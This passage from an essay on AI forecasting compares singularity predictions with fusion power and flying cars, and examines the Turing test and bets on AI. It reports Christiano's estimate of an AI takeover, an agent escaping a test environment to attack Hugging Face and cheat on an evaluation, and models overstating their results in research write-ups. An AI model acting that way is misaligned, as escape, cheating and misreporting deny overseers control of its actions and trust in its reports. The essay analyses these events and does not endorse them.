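Some sceptics give dates. AI Forecast Ledger lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. The forecast is still open, and it now counts as sceptical, though it would have sounded bold in 1995.

### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), his "most important sentence" was that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military.

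He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it down. A few days later, in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% at full speed. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

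These figures are consistent only if most of the risk comes later. A constant risk of 10% a year amounts to about 27% over three years, well below 50%. Christiano said that much of the risk is further in the future.

He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September but spoke as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The usual suspicion that company leaders make forecasts to benefit their companies fits him poorly, since he wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He also has no history of predicting dates that were too early, and he expected slower AI progress on the Mathematical Olympiad than occurred.

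Christiano said that the run of mathematical results and METR's finding about Anthropic had changed his view. METR's finding is also the main reason for the revised *AI 2027* dates, so the two forecasts are not independent. If the doubling METR estimated turns out to be nearer 1.3 times, the bottom of its range, both forecasts will have been too early for the same reason.

Both of Christiano's forecasts are still open. He gave the superintelligence forecast, which runs to November 2027, one chance in three, so he expects it not to come true. The takeover forecast runs to November 2029. If AI companies go at full speed until then and no takeover happens, that will be only mild evidence that he overestimated the danger, because he gave a takeover about even odds under those conditions. If governments slow the companies down, the forecast will not be tested.

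## Fusion power and flying cars as comparisons for AI

Many sceptics compare AI with technologies that people once expected and never got, because nobody can check the open forecasts yet. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum that there was not "the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples from childhood were domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars.

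This is a good reply to anyone who mistakes a vivid picture for evidence, but a poor way to estimate odds, since Pinker chose the examples because they had failed. A year later, *If You Insist* (Pinker, 2009) gave a longer list, parts of which have since come true. It included meat grown in dishes, which Singapore first allowed a company to sell in 2020, and the internet refrigerator, which any large electrical shop now stocks.

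Quiggin joked that superhuman AI is 20 years away, like fusion power, which stays 20 years away however long we wait. Taken literally, the line means 2046, a year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

Most of Quiggin's October 2026 post reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which has a different argument. There he observed that computing was advancing rapidly while progress nearly everywhere else had become very slow. For example, his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. If computing is such an exception, the slow progress of fusion is a poor guide to progress in computing. The review is a better argument against a singularity, which would have to speed up the slow parts of the economy too.

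### Fusion power by 1975

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House, an Indian think tank.

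Reports of the speech differ on how much he promised. Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* (2005) reprints a contemporary summary in which he says only that it will be possible to get energy from controlled fusion. In Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he predicts useful electric power by 1975. The forecast was wrong on either reading. If the milder version requires a reaction that releases more energy than it absorbs, it came true 47 years late. Fusion has yet to supply useful electric power.

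Bhabha suggested that particle accelerators, or even ordinary explosives, might supply the heat to start the reaction, but this doesn't explain his estimate of 20 years. Some scientists at the conference thought he was highly optimistic, but he said he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, made a better forecast when he called fusion a long-range project and said he expected uranium to remain the standard fuel for some time.

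Bhabha kept to his original date, though. When someone at the next conference asked how long fusion would take now, he replied "Twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

### A plan that tied dates to budgets

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of effort, called Logics, and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor (a prototype for commercial power stations).

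| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Moderately expanding | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

The slower Logic II would have cost more than the faster Logic IV because laboratories would have had to pay their staff for more years.

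*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists what the government spent. At 1978 prices, it spent about $330 million on magnetic fusion in 1978, slightly more than Logic II required. By 1990 it was spending about $170 million, when Logic II called for $613 million and Logic III for $746 million. Between 1978 and 1998 it spent about $4.6 billion in total, or 30% of the cost of Logic III.

Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, describes how the schedule for fusion power slipped. In 1980 Congress passed a law for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, just as the energy crisis was ending, but the government never carried it out. In 1990 an official panel recommended 2025 as the new target for a demonstration plant. The expected wait was now 35 years, up from 22 in 1976. The panel assumed that the yearly budget would nearly double by 1996, but that year Congress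 cut it by a third and told the programme to stop working to a schedule, which left it without a target date.

These cuts had little to do with progress in the laboratory. Dean reports that tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the hot fuel with magnets, improved their confinement several-million-fold within two decades. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion’s History*, argues that outside events caused all of the field's big funding gains and losses, and that scientific results were never enough to produce a lasting increase. Demand for fusion energy was also weak, and a contributor to *14th IAEA Conference on Plasma Physics* complained that fusion scientists had themselves tacitly accepted that the world did not urgently need it.

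So the 1976 plan is not really a failed forecast, since nobody met its conditions. But Dean chaired the committee that planned it, so he has an obvious reason to blame funding. Congress's auditors warned in GAO (1979) that "formidable" problems in physics and engineering remained and that others might still be undiscovered. *Fusion Research with a Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, later criticised the programme for a "dead-end focus" that left too little room for other designs.

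Even projects that got money ran late, which also suggests that the planners were too optimistic. The plan scheduled the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor to start in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens) at the end of 1982. ITER, a much larger international tokamak in France, has cost many billions, and in 2024 its managers postponed operation with deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039. Full funding would probably have brought a fusion plant much closer, but I doubt one would have been ready by 1998.

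### From ignition to a power station

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which heats fuel with lasers instead of holding it with magnets, became the first machine to get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than its lasers put in. According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The facility had missed its original target of 2012, and in 2016 its funding agency doubted it would ever succeed.

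The gain of about 1.5 leaves out the electricity that runs the lasers, which was about 300 megajoules. A power station that turned 40% of its fusion energy into electricity would need 750 megajoules of fusion energy from each shot, a gain of about 370, to produce as much electricity as these lasers use. The facility's record gain, set in April 2025, is 4.13 (8.6 megajoules from 2.08; Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026), about one-ninetieth of what the station would need.

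With more efficient lasers that turned 10% of their electricity into light, a gain of 25 would be enough to break even, and a gain of 100 would let the station sell three-quarters of its output. But the station would also have to fire its lasers several times a second, all day, while the National Ignition Facility fires a few times a day at most. Someone would have to mass-produce the fuel capsules, which are the size of a peppercorn and very sensitive to defects. The station would also have to breed its own tritium, which is scarce, and sell its electricity at a price that competes with gas and solar power.

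The facility is mainly for nuclear weapons research and was never meant to do this. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics has forced a temporary limit on laser energy. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an upgrade should eventually raise that energy by 20% and could bring yields of 30 megajoules or more.

By August 2026, no other machine had matched the 2022 result. That month, Shankland (2026) predicted on the blog of the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that the company's SPARC tokamak would be the next to do so. Domain-b's *Viable nuclear fusion power plant may be only 15 years away* reports that when the company started in 2018, its chief executive thought it could put fusion power on the grid "in 15 years". That forecast, for about 2033, is still open.

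The company has also published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned power station, ARC (Proctor, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, 2026). Others are further behind. In August Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). In October the Canadian company General Fusion announced that it had heated plasma to roughly 12 million degrees (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026), but a power station needs about 100 million. The head of India's fusion institute, interviewed in Shaastra's *India needs national fusion energy mission*, hopes for a demonstration reactor by the 2060s.

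### Flying cars

Flying cars have existed for more than 70 years. In the 1950s American regulators certified two aircraft that could also drive on roads, the Airphibian and the Aerocar, but hardly anyone bought one. People imagined flying cars that rise straight up from the driveway. The physics of such machines was never in doubt, but it made them expensive and loud.

A hovering machine stays up by pushing air down. The least power it needs, in theory, is

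P = √(W³ / 2ρA)

where W is its weight, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area its rotors sweep. A two-tonne machine whose rotors sweep 20 square metres, a circle about five metres across, needs at least 390 kilowatts. A car on a motorway uses around 20. Rotors with four times the area would halve the power and make less noise, because they push the air more slowly, but the machine would then be ten metres wide and wouldn't fit in the driveway.

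Safety is harder to fix. Private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At that rate, someone who flew for an hour every working day for 40 years, or about 10,000 hours, would have roughly a 10% chance of a fatal accident. A flying car that breaks down can't stop at the side of the road as a car can, and over a city it may also kill people underneath it, which is one reason governments require pilots to train for so long.

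Cities did try passenger helicopters, a service similar to flying cars. New York Airways flew from the roof of the Pan Am Building in Manhattan until 1977, when a helicopter's landing gear collapsed and its rotor killed five people, one of them on the street below.

Electric air taxis avoid some of these problems by flying fixed routes between landing pads, with a professional pilot or no pilot at all. China certified the first, EHang's two-seat EH216-S, in October 2023, and in March 2025 allowed two companies to carry paying passengers in it. The United States issued rules for training pilots and operating such aircraft in October 2024. But Joby and Archer, the leading American developers, had still not received certificates for their aircraft at the end of 2025, and the German companies Lilium and Volocopter had both become insolvent. Even if these services spread, they will be more like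 cheaper, quieter helicopter services than flying cars that most households would own.

### Which obstacles apply to AI

Fusion and flying cars are late for different reasons, so it matters which of those reasons apply to AI.

AI may be missing some basic science. The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, as the Sun does for fusion and birds do for flight, but such examples don't help much in forecasting when people will build it. Nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities a larger AI system will have. Fusion research suggests that progress can continue without one. In 1982 physicists found that plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once they heat it strongly enough. According to Lee (2026) in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, they used this effect for decades before a Swiss team recently published a reliable way to calculate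 the heating power it requires.

Lack of money is not holding AI back at the moment. The United States spent $4.6 billion on magnetic fusion from 1978 to 1998, or roughly $20 billion at today's prices. By the estimate Matthews gave, companies will invest more than 30 times as much in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. At that rate, AI companies spend about $4 billion in a little over two days. That is about as much as Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded fusion company, has raised in total, including the $1 billion described in World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

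AI money could dry up as fusion money did, but the two technologies earn their keep differently. A fusion machine that gives back 99% of the electricity it uses is worthless to a power company. An AI system that does 60% of a programmer's work can already earn a lot, and its owner can spend the income on a better one. Fusion has to go on asking governments and investors for money until the whole thing works. This seems to me the

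 biggest weakness in the comparison with fusion.

Demand is also stronger for AI than for fusion. Electricity from fusion is the same as electricity from coal, so a fusion plant has to compete on price with every existing source, but there is no cheap, established substitute for a machine that can do any intellectual job. *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026) even credits AI's need for electricity with turning fusion, long mocked as "30 years away", into a fashionable investment.

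Law could delay AI as it delayed flying cars. Governments can easily find and restrict the data centres, chips and power stations that the largest AI systems depend on. But regulators have less time to act than they had with aircraft, because a program needs no airspace and can reach a billion people by download. Driverless cars, which use AI where mistakes can kill people, arrived years later than their makers promised, first in a few cities where regulators allowed them. Hospitals, airlines and courts may be just as slow to hand their work to machines, even if the machines are better at it.

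Law and safety therefore matter less to whether anyone builds the AI than to whether it then quickly transforms the world, as singularity forecasts predict.

### Powered flight and nuclear energy

People can counter examples of technologies that never came with examples of ones that arrived soon after an expert dismissed them. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, *The New York Times* ran an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", guessing that a working machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later.

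The editorial based its figure on how long birds might have needed to evolve wings. Good used evolutionary time similarly in his argument about the lizard, but reached an optimistic conclusion. Insiders could also be too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, in which physicists fired particles at nuclei. So few particles hit that the process used far more energy than it released. But after reading a report of the speech, the physicist Leo Szilard realized that the process would keep itself going if each reaction released neutrons that set off, on average, more than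 one further reaction. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and physicists later found that each split released two or three neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

Fission produced useful power less than 22 years after Rutherford's remark. Time reports that a small reactor supplied all the electricity of Arco, Idaho, for an hour on 17 July 1955. Fusion lacks an advantage that fission has. AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* explains that a fission reactor sustains itself once it becomes critical, while laser fusion needs a fresh input of energy for every shot.

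Good's intelligence explosion has the same form as Szilard's chain reaction, and it depends on a similar number, the k in Yudkowsky's argument. From a list of failed attempts to get power from atoms, Szilard could have learned nothing in 1933 about whether the chain reaction's number could exceed 1 for some element he hadn't tried, so he needed an experiment to find out.

These successes give less support to the rest of the singularity story. In 1955 Britain planned to get 40% of its electricity from nuclear reactors by 1975, but it got about 10%. Airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Nuclear power and airliners both improved rapidly for a few decades and then ran into costs, safety rules and limited demand, much like the technologies on Pinker's list.

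### Choosing the reference class

Estimating AI's chances from other technologies requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. It uses a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record so that a short list never gives a probability of 0% or 100%. A class with no successes in seven cases, for example, gives an estimate of 1 in 9.

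| Reference class | Arrived | Estimated odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker's five futures from 2008, fusion power and everyday flying cars | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Difficult technology forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 11 of 18 | 60% |
| Powered flight and nuclear energy | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| AI goals that researchers expected too early: chess, translation and important theorems | 3 of 3 | 80% |

The estimates range from 11% to 80%, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over another. Most of the classes are biased because people remember their members for having failed or succeeded. The class in the last row is biased in a less obvious way, because it leaves out goals that AI still hasn't reached, such as a robot that can do all the housework.

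The science-fiction writers' forecasts are the fairest sample, because Karnofsky's scorers included every prediction that met their conditions, whether or not it came true. But the 60% figure leaves out seven forecasts that the scorers found ambiguous or nearly right, and counting those as failures lowers it to 44%. The rows also measure different things, because the writers' forecasts had deadlines, while the other technologies only had to arrive eventually. An estimate of 80% therefore can't be used to judge whether human-level AI will come by 2030.

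A larger class would reduce the effect of any single example, but it would include technologies that have less in common with AI. A narrower class, limited to technologies with ample funding, strong demand and early versions that sell, would suit AI better and probably give higher odds. But those criteria will seem natural to someone who already expects AI soon, which is a reason to be suspicious of them.

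The intelligence explosion has hardly any comparable cases to count. Population growth and the nuclear chain reaction, two of the feedback loops described so far, come close. Population growth slowed long before it reached infinity, but the chain reaction worked. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50% for one success in two cases, the same as it gives for no cases at all.

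## Changing standards for what counts as success

People can count how many AI goals have been achieved only if they agree on what achieving them means, and often they don't. Once a machine can do a task, many people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence, a tendency called the AI effect. It could make a correct forecast of an intelligent machine look like a failure, because people changed the standard after the machine arrived.

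### Two versions of the AI effect

According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, the earliest known version of the idea comes from Bertram Raphael, a leader of the Shakey robot project. In 1970 he described AI as a label for problems people did "not yet know how to solve properly" with a computer. McCorduck later called it an "odd paradox" that other fields soon absorbed AI's practical successes, which became "silent partners" in those fields. For example, a program that reads addresses on envelopes becomes postal equipment, and AI researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved.

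When people stop calling a technology AI once it works, the field can look less successful than it is, but this doesn't affect whether a clearly worded forecast came true. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, and Deep Blue beat the champion whether or not anyone still calls chess programs AI.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a stronger claim at about the same time. According to his *CV*, he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. People who think this way would never accept that a forecast of an intelligent machine had come true.

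But people also have a good reason to abandon a test if it turns out to measure less than they expected. Suppose they chose it because they thought only a generally intelligent machine could pass. If a machine that can do nothing else passes, they have learned that the test doesn't require general intelligence. The best way to distinguish this from Tesler's explanation is to look at what people wrote before the machine succeeded.

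### What chess turned out to require

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. In his view, a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might announce that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

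In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match. In an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without deep thought to flying without flapping wings, and said music and literature were different because they required a soul.

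Hofstadter had a better reason for changing his mind about chess than Tesler's theorem suggests. In 1979 he had described what he thought a chess champion would have to be like, and Deep Blue was nothing like it. Davis points out that Deep Blue couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter admitted he had been wrong about chess, but his standard for intelligence, general ability, stayed roughly the same. Tesler's explanation would seem more likely if Hofstadter also dropped music and literature as soon as machines mastered them.

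The AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best human chess players. Deep Blue won its rematch against Garry Kasparov in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), McDermott admitted his mistake but still thought the machine unintelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

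McDermott rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into unintelligent steps, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind. Suppose grandmasters choose moves by comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. People call this insight because the right position simply occurs to the player, but they would call the same process mechanical in a computer because they could watch it check all 10,000.

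McDermott's distinction helps identify unfair changes of standard. If someone objects that a machine is too narrow, a later machine could have the abilities it lacks, but the objection that a machine is only computing would apply to any computer, whatever it did.

Other people didn't change their standards. Simon told the same reporter that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it could discard useless moves as well as calculate. The philosopher John Searle said he could say the same about his pocket calculator, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had held that view for years, so his standard hadn't changed, but no chess result could have met it. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go. Computers mastered Go about twenty years later, again without becoming generally intelligent.

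### Passing the Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. If the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. Many people treat this figure as the pass mark for his test, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that it was a separate prediction.

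In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe an experiment with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first released their results in 2025. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human.

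Jones and Bergen told the language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

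| AI system | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who can't tell the machine from the person should pick the machine as the human half the time. By that standard, both models passed when they had a persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in almost three games out of four. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and a newer model, GPT-5, which scored 59%, while ELIZA scored 17%. A model also passed in Finland, where researchers had expected local judges to be harder to fool because models have seen much less Finnish than English (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026).

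Turing's prediction has come true, about 25 years late, but it was less demanding than it sounds. Prolific interrogators were right 73% of the time against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of the level Turing predicted.

The persona's effect is the best evidence that the Turing test measures something other than intelligence. Instructions to be shy and use slang doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, but they don't make a model any better at reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess, mathematics and poetry. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine that knows too much now has to hide it. Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly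 measuring "humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen reject the objection that a machine can pass the test with simple tricks. They argue that tricks alone can't make it seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, as the test requires. This is a good defence of the result, but doesn't make it evidence of intelligence, and *RogueAI* (2026) reports that few researchers treat it as such. Fluent, relevant text was once a rare sign of thought, but any chatbot can now produce it.

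In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) thinks critics have been unfair to Turing. He traces six common objections, including that the test encourages fooling people, largely to an influential reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Turing wanted the machine to cope with almost any field of human endeavour, and an interrogator who spent the five minutes on several fields would set a harder test than one who asked only about the weather.

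Some critics said long before 2025 that judges were too easy to fool, and their standard hasn't changed. Someone who used to accept a five-minute chat as proof of intelligence and now demands more has changed their standard, but for much the same reason as Hofstadter.

### Altman's singularity

Forecasters can also change a standard, usually by lowering it. In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as adding that he had been waiting for this his whole life. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk made the same claim online.

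Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation.

A year earlier, Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" had already described a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on this view, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That makes the claim nearly impossible to refute. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicts an unmistakable break, which he still dates to 2045.

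Altman uses "singularity" more loosely than Vinge, whose definition requires greater-than-human intelligence to exist. In September, two months after the podcast, Altman still described OpenAI as being on a path towards superintelligence. His more specific forecasts deserve more credit. Fortune (2025) quotes his prediction that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and AI's mathematical results this year fit that description.

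Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reply that OpenAI's systems have neither of the singularity's two features, repeated self-improvement by machines and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. They attribute this "precise meaning" to Vinge, but their definition is narrower than his, which also allowed for superhuman intelligence in people who work closely with computers or have improved brains.

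On self-improvement, they argue that a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed after training. The model that attacked Hugging Face was exactly the same afterwards. To make it smarter, people would need to train it again with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

All of that is true, but Good's explosion requires only that machines design better machines, not that a machine change itself. Engineers have designed ever faster computers without altering their own brains, and a model with fixed parameters could design its successor in the same way. Riemer and Peter's better point is that AI's contributions, such as writing code and generating training data, still take place within projects that people start. How much longer that will matter depends on how much of the research AI can do.

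They also object to the claim that machines could surpass people. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense.

If ranking intelligence on a single scale makes no sense, critics can't also claim that machine intelligence falls short of ours. Forecasters don't need such a scale, because Good's definition compares a machine with people on each intellectual activity separately. A machine that outperformed people in all of them would meet the definition, with or without a body.

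Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, gave a different reason for doubting Altman. He said that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas the OpenAI models were pursuing a task people had given them, and people could still shut them down. His concern is reasonable, but it adds a condition that Good, who hoped his machine would be docile, never set.

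Altman's critics are right that the attack on Hugging Face was not proof of a singularity, but some of their arguments would apply just as well to a machine that could do everything. Older definitions provide a fairer test because they were written before anyone knew what today's AI would be like.

### The old definitions in December 2026

| Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction | Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Met |
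| Good's ultraintelligent machine | A machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person | Unmet |
| Vinge's superhuman intelligence | Intelligence greater than human exists, in machines or in people aided by them | Undecidable |
| Runaway self-improvement | Machines design better machines, which design better ones still | Unmet, though it may have begun |

Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so one clear exception is enough to show that no machine meets it, and there are many exceptions. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which means its work fell short of the professional's on nearly three in five projects.

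AI systems still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

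In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. In at least part of mathematics, then, AI can now do things that the cleverest people could not. This doesn't meet Good's standard, which requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. But the exceptions are disappearing quickly, since the best agent had scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025.

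The same proof makes Vinge's standard impossible to apply. If intelligence has to be greater than human in only one important field, both the proof and Deep Blue qualify. If it has to be greater in every field, the standard is about the same as Good's and nothing qualifies. Vinge also counts people working with computers, which makes the standard even harder to apply, because a mathematician with an AI system can certainly outdo one without. Further experiments wouldn't resolve this, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what counts as greater-than-human intelligence.

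Vinge also expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence became possible. This claim is easier to judge, because the human era hasn't ended. Mathematics has changed faster than almost anyone predicted, but the economy and employment have not. People still decide which AI systems to build and when to switch them off.

Runaway self-improvement needs machines that can invent better ways to make machines. Epoch AI tested for this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already seen the method,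 so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, points the other way, but the two findings are compatible. AI can make researchers much faster by writing their code and running their experiments, even if people still have most of the best ideas. An intelligence explosion would require more than a research group working twice as fast. Each improvement would have to lead to a larger or quicker one, with people no longer limiting the pace.

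Nobody has shown that an explosion has started, but it would be hard to rule out, because the early part of an explosion looks like ordinary fast growth. Fast growth can also be mistaken for the start of an explosion. The 1960 population curve fitted the data for decades, but no explosion occurred.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Agreeing on the terms before anyone knows the result can prevent arguments like these. Kurzweil and Kapor did so in 2002, when they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

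Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

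These rules set a much stricter test than a five-minute chat, and Kurzweil published them more than twenty years before any machine passed the shorter test. Neither man can now claim that two hours was always too short or too long. The rules also clarify that "by 2029" in the bet's headline means by the end of that year.

The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test leave some important matters, including the choice of judges, to a committee made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they both accept. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness they were questioning to ignore its previous instructions, so judges who know such tricks might be much harder to fool than ordinary people.

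A test session also has to include at least three trials, but Kurzweil didn't specify how many the computer must pass. A computer with a 60% chance of passing each trial would have a 94% chance of passing at least one of three, but a 22% chance of passing all three. The committee's choice between those two requirements could decide the bet.

Other rules have become outdated or were odd from the start. One bars human participants whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, including by "the use of an external computer". Taken literally, this would have disqualified most office workers in 2002. Kurzweil and Kapor can fix such problems by agreeing to change the rules, and one permitted reason is that the rules don't fit Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. That is sensible, but it lets them reopen the question of what counts as human-level intelligence, which the rules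 were supposed to settle.

The bet is still open. The San Diego results don't decide it, because the conversations lasted 15 minutes at most and each interrogator compared the machine with only one person. But Kurzweil is probably the favourite. By October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a computer an 85% chance of passing in time (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

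### Metaculus's question on general AI

Since 2020, Metaculus users have been forecasting when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Manifold copied the question's detailed criteria for its own betting market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

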